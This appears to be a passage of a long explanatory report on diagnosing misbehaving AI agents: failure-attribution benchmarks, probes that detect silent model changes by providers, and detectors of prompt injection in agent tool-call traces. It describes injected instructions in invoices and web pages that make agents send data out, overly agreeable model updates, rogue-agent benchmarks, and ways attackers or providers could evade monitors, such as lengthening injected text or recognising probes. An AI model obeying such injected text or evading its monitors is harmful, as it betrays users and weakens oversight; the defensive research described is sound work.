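Researchers test such methods by giving them the trace of a failed run and asking which agent caused the failure and at which step. Shah reports that the best accuracy for identifying the exact step on the Who&When benchmark was only about 14%. *DeFA* (2026), which traces how an error spreads from step to step, improved on earlier methods by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the underlying model.

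Chen and colleagues built a successor dataset of 220 failed runs from three systems, with complete traces and the software needed to rerun them. The best method that only read the traces found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy for the exact step only slightly, to 33.3%. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. The experts who labelled the runs sometimes disagreed at first, particularly about the exact step.

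A much larger 2026 benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs with known causes. *Who&When Pro* replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then injected one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only the cases in which that error turned success into failure.

Scores on this benchmark can be higher, but they are hard to interpret. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 of its runs, all from an agent that plays text games. The models found the exact faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs. A simple classifier that looked only at the words in each step separately found it in every run. The injected errors had left recognisable marks, and in 310 of the runs the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Small models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage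 points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

Natural failures, which agents cause on their own, are a better guide to everyday use than injected errors. Xu and Gao used another benchmark, AFTraj, and found that a word classifier located 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. There were only 55 natural failures, so the last figure is approximate.

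These tests also cover a narrower problem than the invoice company's. Every run in *Who&When Pro* is already known to have failed, and its 18 kinds of error are failures of perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination, but the company's agent might have handled every invoice correctly on Tuesday. A model that finds the step where the extra calls began can save an investigator time, but someone still has to establish whether an attacker, a fault, a new model or a new kind of order caused them.

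The table sets out the evidence for and against each cause.

| Cause | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Unusual runs share a source; the inputs contain instructions to the agent; deleting these restores normal behaviour; data or money goes to an unfamiliar recipient | Old, trusted inputs produce the same change; the anomaly remains after the suspicious content is gone. Normal cost and call counts are only weak evidence against an attack |
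| Error | Calls fail or repeat; the anomaly follows a deployment; it affects every agent that uses one tool; it appears with live tools but not with recorded answers | Tools return correct data on time; undoing the deployment makes no difference; a replay under the original conditions is normal |
| Model drift | Old inputs and recorded tool answers give new results with the same prompt and software; other agents on the same model change too | Old inputs still give the old results; the old model handles the new inputs in the same unusual way; only one supplier or type of order is affected |
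| Changed business conditions | The responsible department confirms the change; independent records show it; the extra steps match the new work; the old model also takes them | Nobody can confirm the change; old inputs produce the same anomaly; the extra calls have nothing to do with the new work |

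## Can a baseline show that the model itself has changed?

A replay of old invoices tests the agent's software and the model together. To check the model alone, the company can regularly send it the same few prompts, with no tools and no new invoices, and compare the answers with ones it stored earlier. This is called probing, and the stored answers are a baseline for the model. Because the prompts never change, a lasting change in the answers has to come from the provider's side, not from the company's customers, its databases or a supplier's invoice.

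### Why a model can change unnoticed

The customer of a hosted model sees only a name and the text it returns. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the provider assembles the configuration behind that name for each request. It includes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a system prompt (standing instructions added to the user's text), filters against misuse, settings for choosing words, the serving software and the hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

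A provider can compress a model by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes it cheaper to run but alters its answers slightly. Updates can also go wrong. In April 2025 one made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

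Dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should prevent this confusion. OpenAI has also returned a "system fingerprint" with some responses, a code for the configuration that produced the response, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. Even the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one came with only 18.8% of responses. If the codes came in random order, an alert on every change would go off for more than four in five responses.

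This does not prove that the answers changed. OpenAI does not publicly document exactly what the code covers, and it now marks the field as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the codes but did not compare the answers.

### Random answers and changed behaviour

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch between today's answer and a stored one does not show that the model has changed. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, for a doubtful invoice, the invoice agent's model answers "pay" 90% of the time and "hold" 10% of the time. If the company stored 100 such answers and asked the same model again, about 18 would not match (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%).

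The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses each token. If the operator sets it to zero, the software always picks the most likely token. The answers can still vary, as in replay tests, because the probabilities themselves fluctuate. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the next-token probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

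Even a real difference is easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of OpenAI's models from March and June 2023. GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at answering 500 questions about whether a number was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The decline disappeared on a test of 500 composite numbers. Each version would have scored about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

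Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that the model had lost any ability. Its behaviour had changed for certain prompts, and it took slightly different prompts to bring the ability out. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether such a model is getting better or worse.

A change in behaviour alone can cause problems for an operator, because the agent's prompts stay the same when the model changes. But rewording the prompts may fix the agent without a change of model. The 2023 comparison also used versions that OpenAI had publicly released as different, so it did not test for unannounced changes.

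### How a probe works

Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025, gets around the random choice of words by recording the probabilities instead. Some providers will return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The company can then proceed as follows:

1. It sends a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and asks for one token of output. It does this ten times and stores the log-probabilities as the reference.
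2. Later, it sends the same prompt ten more times.
3. For each token, it averages the log-probabilities in each batch and takes the difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences, ignoring their signs, is the test statistic S.
4. To see how large S can be by chance, it mixes the 20 readings, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. It repeats this many times. The share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

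Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.70, −1.20 and −2.10 in the reference, and now have −0.82, −1.05 and −2.13. Then S is (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.10. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.10, the p-value is 0.004 and chance is a poor explanation.

One letter is enough because further training or compression usually changes weights throughout the model, so even an unrelated prompt gets slightly different probabilities. A change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that ends answers sooner, could go undetected.

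Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking and two other methods on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They made the copies by training the models a little further, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by how often an altered copy looked more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92, a repeated multiple-choice algebra test 0.88, and a comparison of whole responses 0.67. The margins of error for the top two overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is its cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the comparison of responses.

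### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They flagged a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum, so the count probably leaves out many small changes.

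Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes were on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined had about one suspected change per endpoint every four years, compared with about one per endpoint every year at the other seven companies. Most of those seven host models that other companies developed, so the hosting may matter more than whether the weights are open.

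No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked some of them about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 were false alarms, or what changed in the others. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

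None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a suspected change. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 different fingerprints for one of them, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many of the configurations behind a model name give nearly the same answers. Switching between configurations may also make the readings noisier, in which case a limit of 12 standard deviations would miss more changes.

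The biggest practical limit is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

### Probing with text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities. At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same first token for the same prompt every time. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, and tiny fluctuations decide which one the model outputs. A slight change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model stops producing one of the two tokens.

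To find border inputs, the company tries many very short prompts three times each and keeps five that gave more than one answer. It stores 50 answers to each. At every later check it sends each prompt three times and compares the mix of answers with the stored mix.

If a tie is intact, all three answers will still match a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. All five prompts would do this by chance about once in 1,000 checks. With hourly checks, that is about nine times a year, so it makes sense to wait and see whether a change lasts.

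On altered copies of nine models, this method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest earlier method that uses only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days.

One of the eight changes has a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two of the others may have been similar swaps, and the remaining five are unexplained. This is better confirmation than the 37 earlier changes received, but it covers only one change.

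### Is it the model the provider advertises?

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show whether it served the right model on the first day. If the weights are public, a company can run its own copy of the model and compare the provider's answers with the copy's.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the provider once each and run each prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model. They score each response by where its tokens rank in the copy's list of possible tokens, ordered from most to least likely. For each prompt, they note where the provider's response ranks among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, these ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest, so bunched ranks show that the models differ. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest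 provider can't easily recognise the test and treat it specially.

The rank test was good at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, but worse at detecting compression. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a compressed model from none to all. Averaged across those shares, the test detected the substitution 39% to 64% of the time for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions of two of them, it detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate.

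Zhu and colleagues also tried the rank test on live services, where it flagged a Llama model at two hosting companies in more than 95% of trials. A rival test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response. Once the researchers put it back, the rival test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

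*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general problem, which is that honest providers can serve the same model in different ways. One may choose words more randomly than another, discourage repetition, add a default system prompt or store the weights more compactly. Each choice alters the text, so a test against one reference setup can wrongly flag an honest provider. Raising the limit until every legitimate setup passes prevents this, but may also let real substitutions through. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank test this way, it never caught a provider that used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

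Their own method, API-TAIL, relies on the fact that a legitimate setting tends to shift all the responses together, whereas a substitute model that answers one request in ten produces a few very odd responses and leaves the rest unchanged. The auditor uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how improbable each response is, in standard deviations from a typical one. The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the common shift, and counts the responses that still score above 3.

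The auditor sets the limit for this count by simulating honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate setups. For each setup, the auditor finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit. In one experiment, the limit was 7. If a provider swapped the model for 10% of 200 requests, about 20 responses would come from the substitute, and the audit would catch the swap if at least 8 of the 200 responses stood out.

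API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. When 10% of responses came from a substitute model, it detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It detected 33% or 42% of these cases with short responses, depending on who served the older release, and almost none in one setting with long responses. Mei and colleagues simulated the substitutions by mixing responses from two models, so the results don't show how often real providers substitute models.

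The audit's result depends heavily on which setups are listed as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the audit flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time instead of 3.5%.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Detection in tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the provider | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Score of 0.92 on altered models | Unknown on live endpoints |
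| Border inputs | Text only, at a very low temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Score of 0.90 on altered models | Unknown on live endpoints |
| Rank test | Text, and a local copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses per audit | 39% to 64% for 4-bit compression; about 5% for two 8-bit models | 6% to 9% when the same model ran on different hardware |
| API-TAIL | Text, and a local copy of the model | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor per audit | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests substituted | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints |

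The detection figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The choice depends more on what the company wants to know. If a provider starts to discourage repetition, it is still serving the advertised model, but the invoice agent might stop repeating invoice numbers in its notes. To monitor for drift, the company should therefore compare the endpoint with its own past behaviour. Before accusing a provider of selling one model as another, the company would do better to use API-TAIL.

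A provider that wanted to hide a change could learn to recognise a probe that sends the letter "x" every hour, and return the old answer. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some probes secret and replacing them over time. If responses to the public probes stay steady while responses to the secret ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. A stronger solution is attestation, in which the provider runs the model in protected hardware that signs each response and ties it to a record of the exact weights and settings. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and key-management systems that do not yet exist for AI.

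### When the provider has made the mistake

Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of August 2025 would have looked like model drift to its customers. One bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Most complaints were vaguer. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and Anthropic says the result looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

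The routing bug began on August 5, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. It deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the bug began. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records that the company found another affected model as late as September 12. Anthropic closed the incident on September 17.

Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed tests that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and has promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

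A customer's probes could easily have missed the routing bug too. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, a border-input check of 15 requests had about an 11% chance of including at least one bad response. In the worst hour, at 16%, the check would typically have included two or three, which might not have stood out. These figures assume that every request was equally likely to be affected. But the bug hit some users far more than others, so it might have affected most of one customer's probes and none of another's.

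The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 lay outside the model, so probes of the API would correctly have shown no change. But the faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. A company using it could have seen its agent become forgetful, repeat itself and choose odd tools, and might well have blamed the model. Fortune reported that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous declines in the quality of Claude Code's code.

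Here too, testing before release missed the problems. The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and lasted 15 days. The instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of internal tests. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

Customers may know very little at the start of an incident. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. OpenAI listed three affected parts of the API and said it was investigating a potential issue, but initially gave no cause or symptoms. A customer whose agent misbehaved that morning had reason to suspect the provider, but could not tell whether a server had broken or an update was bad.

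Probes are most useful alongside the agent's own baseline. If the invoice agent's costs jump on Tuesday and the probe readings shift the same day, coincidence is unlikely. The log-probability study found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so the chance of an unrelated one on any given day is about 1 in 420. If the readings stay steady, the company should look first at its own software, its tools and the invoices, although steady readings don't rule out a fault that affects only a few requests or only long conversations.

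Probes cannot show whether the provider made a mistake or meant to change the model. If the readings later return to their old values, the provider has probably undone something, but the customer will have had to decide what to do before then. The customer can re-test the agent, switch models, wait, or send the provider specific examples of what went wrong. Anthropic says such examples helped it isolate the 2025 bugs.

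## How well do baselines reveal attacks?

A baseline can reveal an attack only if the attack changes something the operator records. The hidden text in the supplier invoices does this by adding three tool calls and an email to an outside address. Probes of the model would miss this attack because it arrives in the invoices.

### Attacks that disturb the signals and attacks that do not

Prompt injection is easiest to detect when it makes an agent contact a new address. In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent built on a small open-weight model read web pages with hidden instructions to send data to an outside address. It did so in almost nine runs out of ten, but never contacted that address in 120 runs with harmless pages. The researchers knew which address to look for, whereas an operator has to notice that an address is unfamiliar, which is hard if the agent visits new sites every day.

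Stolen credentials can show up in the bill, because someone with the company's API key for the model can run other work at the company's expense. The invoice agent's 400 daily runs cost about $48, so a thief who spends $50 a day roughly doubles the total. The median cost per invoice would not change, because the agent still handles each invoice as before.

Other attacks stay within the agent's normal tools and volumes. Suppose an attacker changes the bank account number in a supplier's record. The agent makes its usual six calls, spends its usual $0.12 and pays the wrong person. An attacker who increases the misuse slowly may even shift a regularly updated baseline until the misuse counts as normal.

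Many real prompt injections may be of this quiet kind. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, analysed 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. More than 90% of these hidden texts had no instructions, only extra content such as lists of skills. An agent reading such a résumé would probably take its usual steps but rate the applicant too highly.

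### Learning the structure of normal runs

*TraceAegis* builds a learned baseline from the names, inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record all of these, so the method needs no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning. It learns in three steps, which the agent that guides patients to hospital departments illustrates:

1. It gives each tool a level according to how early the tool appears in normal runs. The tool that lists symptom keywords is on the first level and the tool that recommends departments is on the second. The departments' own tools share the third, because the agent can call them in any order.
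2. It splits each run into units that follow these levels. A run that sends a patient to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
3. A language model summarises similar units as rules. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopaedics, the rule accepts either.

The method splits each new run into units in the same way and flags the run if any unit has never occurred before. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the details fit the rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

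The developers tested the method on two simulated agents, the hospital agent and one that submits purchase requests for a car maker. Each agent produced 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had a new sequence of tools. The rest had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

The method did best on the hospital runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, where it caught 96% of the abnormal runs, and 97% of the runs it flagged were abnormal. Without the learned rules, DeepSeek-V3 caught 78%. The rules helped most with familiar sequences in the purchasing test, where the model GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of 150 on its own and 130 with the rules. Removing the levels cut GPT-OSS-120B's precision on the hospital runs from 93% to 44%, partly because the rules mixed up visits to unrelated departments.

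These scores cover anomalies of any origin. Some of the abnormal runs came from malicious instructions, but a recommendation tool with a faulty table could also refer patients with back pain to psychiatry. If the hospital opened a new department, the method would flag its first patients because no earlier unit includes them. An investigator would still have to find the cause of each anomaly.

The method was also tested on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities while the company's own testers attacked it. The method detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, or 94%. However, that agent normally works through the same five stages in order, which makes a change of order easy to spot. The paper also gives no false-positive rate for this test.

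### Which parts of a tool call give an attack away?

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors that read different parts of a tool call. Most of the evidence comes from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks such as managing files and setting alarms. It supplied 605 normal runs and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered tool inputs, tool results or both.

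The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks a detector catches against its false-positive rate as its threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal run. Suppose three attacked runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two normal runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The attacked run has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

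The AUROC was 0.64 with metadata alone (the tool's name, a number computed from its arguments and the length of its response). Zavrak then converted the arguments and responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With these, the same type of classifier reached 0.92, and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975. OpenTelemetry leaves arguments and results out of traces by default, so a company that keeps the defaults loses most of this signal.

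Checking content did not reveal every attack. A classifier caught 37% of 57 runs in which the attacker had altered only the inputs to tools, compared with 87% when both inputs and results had changed. A single changed file path looks much like ordinary variation, as would a single changed bank account number. On a second benchmark, with shorter runs and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.78.

The scores on RAS-Eval may also be too high. All its attacked runs came from one language model, while its normal runs came from eight. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model, but the text of the runs might have. A classifier could then have scored higher by recognising the model's style.

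How researchers divide their data can inflate scores much more. They often split runs at random into training and test sets, so runs of the same task end up in both. Each task tends to use its own tools, so a classifier can memorise which tasks have many attacked runs without learning what an attack looks like. Metadata scored an AUROC of 0.90 with a random split, but 0.64 when Zavrak kept all runs of a task in the same set. For content, the AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. The lower figures are the better guide for a company whose agents will take on new tasks.

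### Why a high AUROC can mean mostly false alerts

Even an accurate AUROC is a poor guide to how many alerts will be real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including those of TraceAegis and Zavrak. Attacks and other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the runs in test sets that also included normal runs. No evaluation varied that share. Six didn't test on data from a second source, and only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed relevant work.

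Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests, starting with a benchmark that Pinjari (2026) introduced in *AgentDrift*. It has 12,536 synthetic runs by agents for email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. *DriftNet* (2026), which uses the same data, describes several kinds of attacked run. In some, the agent obeys the attacker for a step or two and then returns to its task, and in others it acts on the attacker's instruction only several steps later. Some normal runs are designed to look suspicious, for example because the agent has to deal with a genuine security warning. Pinjari found that these runs misled even the language model checking the labels.

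Abbasi and colleagues trained one detector on ten features of behaviour, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the responses. Of their detectors, this one is the most like the invoice agent's baseline. Another added counts of each tool, a third added the order of the tools, and a fourth used all the text in the run. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked runs in the training data.

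Suppose that attackers succeed in 2% of a company's runs, which is 20 in every 1,000. The detector with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879. On the test data it caught 77.1% of attacked runs and wrongly flagged 19.2% of normal ones:

- attacks caught: 20 × 0.771 = 15
- false alerts: 980 × 0.192 = 188
- precision: 15 / (15 + 188), or 0.076 before rounding

The company would get about 12 false alerts for every real one. AUROC does not reflect this because it compares one attacked run with one normal run, regardless of how common each is. The table gives the same calculation for all four detectors.

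| Information used | AUROC | Attacks caught, out of 20 | False alerts per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 16 | 278 | 5% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 15 | 188 | 8% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 14 | 44 | 24% |
| All text | 0.999 | 15 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect precision in the last row probably comes from how the data were made. Each category of run had its own template, and the detector could learn the templates. For instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training runs but only 5% of the attacked ones.

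TraceAegis's precision would also fall if abnormal runs were rarer. About half the runs in its test were abnormal, and its best scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal ones. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, it would raise about 19 real alerts and 33 false ones per 1,000 runs, reducing its precision from 97% to about 37%.

Precision also depends on how many of the attack-free runs look suspicious. The detector with tool counts flagged 12% of the ordinary runs and 39% of those that only looked suspicious. With 2% of runs attacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the other runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they all looked suspicious. A company that has just taken on new customers or a new warehouse probably has more runs that look suspicious, so its false alerts would increase when attacks are hardest to tell from business changes.

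### New tools and a second benchmark

Agents acquire new tools over time, and a detector has no training data on them. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools during testing, so that the detectors treated them as unknown. When no names were hidden, adding tool counts to the behavioural features raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.879. When the names were visible in only 48% of calls, adding the counts no longer helped (0.825). When all names were hidden, adding them lowered the AUROC to 0.787. The detector that used the order of tools fell further, from 0.936 to 0.674. A company that chose its detector by the scores on familiar tools could therefore end up with the worst one after replacing half of its tools.

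This happened because the training data included no unknown tools, and the detectors ended up treating them as suspicious. When every tool was unknown, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector that used tool counts and from 4.5% to 74% for the one that used tool order. A software release that renamed the tools could therefore set off alerts on most normal runs. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training kept the order-based detector's false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, although its AUROC still fell to 0.794.

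The detectors also relied heavily on the length of tools' responses, which an attacker can partly control. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the injected text, the detector with tool counts caught 3% of attacks instead of 77%. They did not test whether the longer text would still work on the agent.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, consists of recorded runs on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on these runs, no better than guessing. Detectors of the same types reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the runs contain signals that distinguish attacks. Part of that signal is again an artefact, because five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the successfully attacked runs and in no normal run. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and how their runs were produced, and Abbasi and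 colleagues could not tell which difference caused the AgentDrift detectors to fail.

One method, Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor, did work on both benchmarks. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. The model is not given the tools' results, so it never receives the injected text. AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark, and with Llama 3.3 70B its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930.

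AlignmentCheck needs no record of past runs because the user's request serves as a declared baseline for each run. This may explain why it carried over to new tools and tasks, though the experiment was not designed to test that. AlignmentCheck also depends on the tools' names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name in AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

The monitor still raised too many alerts. By its own decision rule, it flagged 90% of the attacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of the normal ones. If 2% of runs were attacked, that would mean 18 real alerts and 170 false ones per 1,000 runs, a precision of 0.096. With the newer model Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of the normal runs, and precision rose to 0.32. The newer model did not help on AgentDrift, where the same combination flagged 31% of the normal runs, counting those designed to look suspicious,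 and precision was 0.054.

All these figures come from limited data. A single language model wrote the AgentDrift runs. The AgentDojo runs came from five older models, and one version of GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the successful attacks. Only 392 AgentDojo runs were normal, so the false-positive rates for that dataset are imprecise. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo before, which may have helped its score. Nobody in these tests tried to evade the detectors, but a real attacker might. If newer models resist more injections, successful attacks will become rarer, which will lower precision further unless the false-positive rate also falls.

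### The older argument about rare attacks

People who monitored computers knew this problem long before language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if a detector flagged every intrusion record and wrongly flagged one normal record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

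Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. Anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for the imagined network. Axelsson also expected most people to lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. He based that estimate on studies of industrial control rooms because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

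In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a different objection, that machine learning works best in a closed world, where the training examples cover everything the system will meet. But an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks unlike any it has seen, while normal activity keeps changing too. Their argument would lead us to expect the failures with new tools and a second benchmark.

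An agent's operator has one advantage over the operator of Axelsson's network: each run combines many records, so an attack affects a larger share of runs than of records. But few companies know that share. One of the few measurements, the 1% of résumés with hidden text, counts attempts whether or not they worked. If attacks affected 0.1% of runs, only one in 250 alerts from the detector that uses tool counts would indicate a real attack.

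A test set can understate the share of false alerts if misbehaviour is more common in it than in real use. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, calculates that 60% of the alerts from its language-model judge would be real, compared with 9% for a set of fixed patterns. It assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue, as in its test set. If only 2% were, about 26% of the judge's alerts would be real.

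### When is low precision acceptable?

The invoice company had reason to spend $1,000 investigating a possible $20,000 loss whenever the probability of an attack was above 5%. A precision of 7.6% is above that threshold, but with 400 runs a day, the detector with tool counts would raise about 81 alerts. That is far too many to investigate fully, so the first check has to be quick. If a clerk can compare the payee's account with the supplier's confirmed details in two minutes, 81 alerts take less than three hours a day. This check would find a diverted payment, but it wouldn't detect the theft of a customer list.

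Combining detectors can also reduce false alerts. Suppose the company adds a check for unfamiliar recipients, which flags 80% of attacks and 5% of normal runs. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, alerting only when both flag a run would reduce the 15 real and 188 false alerts to about 12 and 9. Precision would rise from 8% to 57%, but the company would miss three more attacks. The improvement would be smaller if the same event, such as a new supplier, triggered both detectors. If the second check flagged 30% of the first detector's false alerts, 56 would remain and precision would be only 18%.

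*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alert is too costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alerts. The invoice company, for instance, could wait to act until the detector had flagged several invoices from the same supplier. Waiting makes sense when each misuse does little harm, but it is a poor policy for an email containing bank details, because nobody can take the email back.

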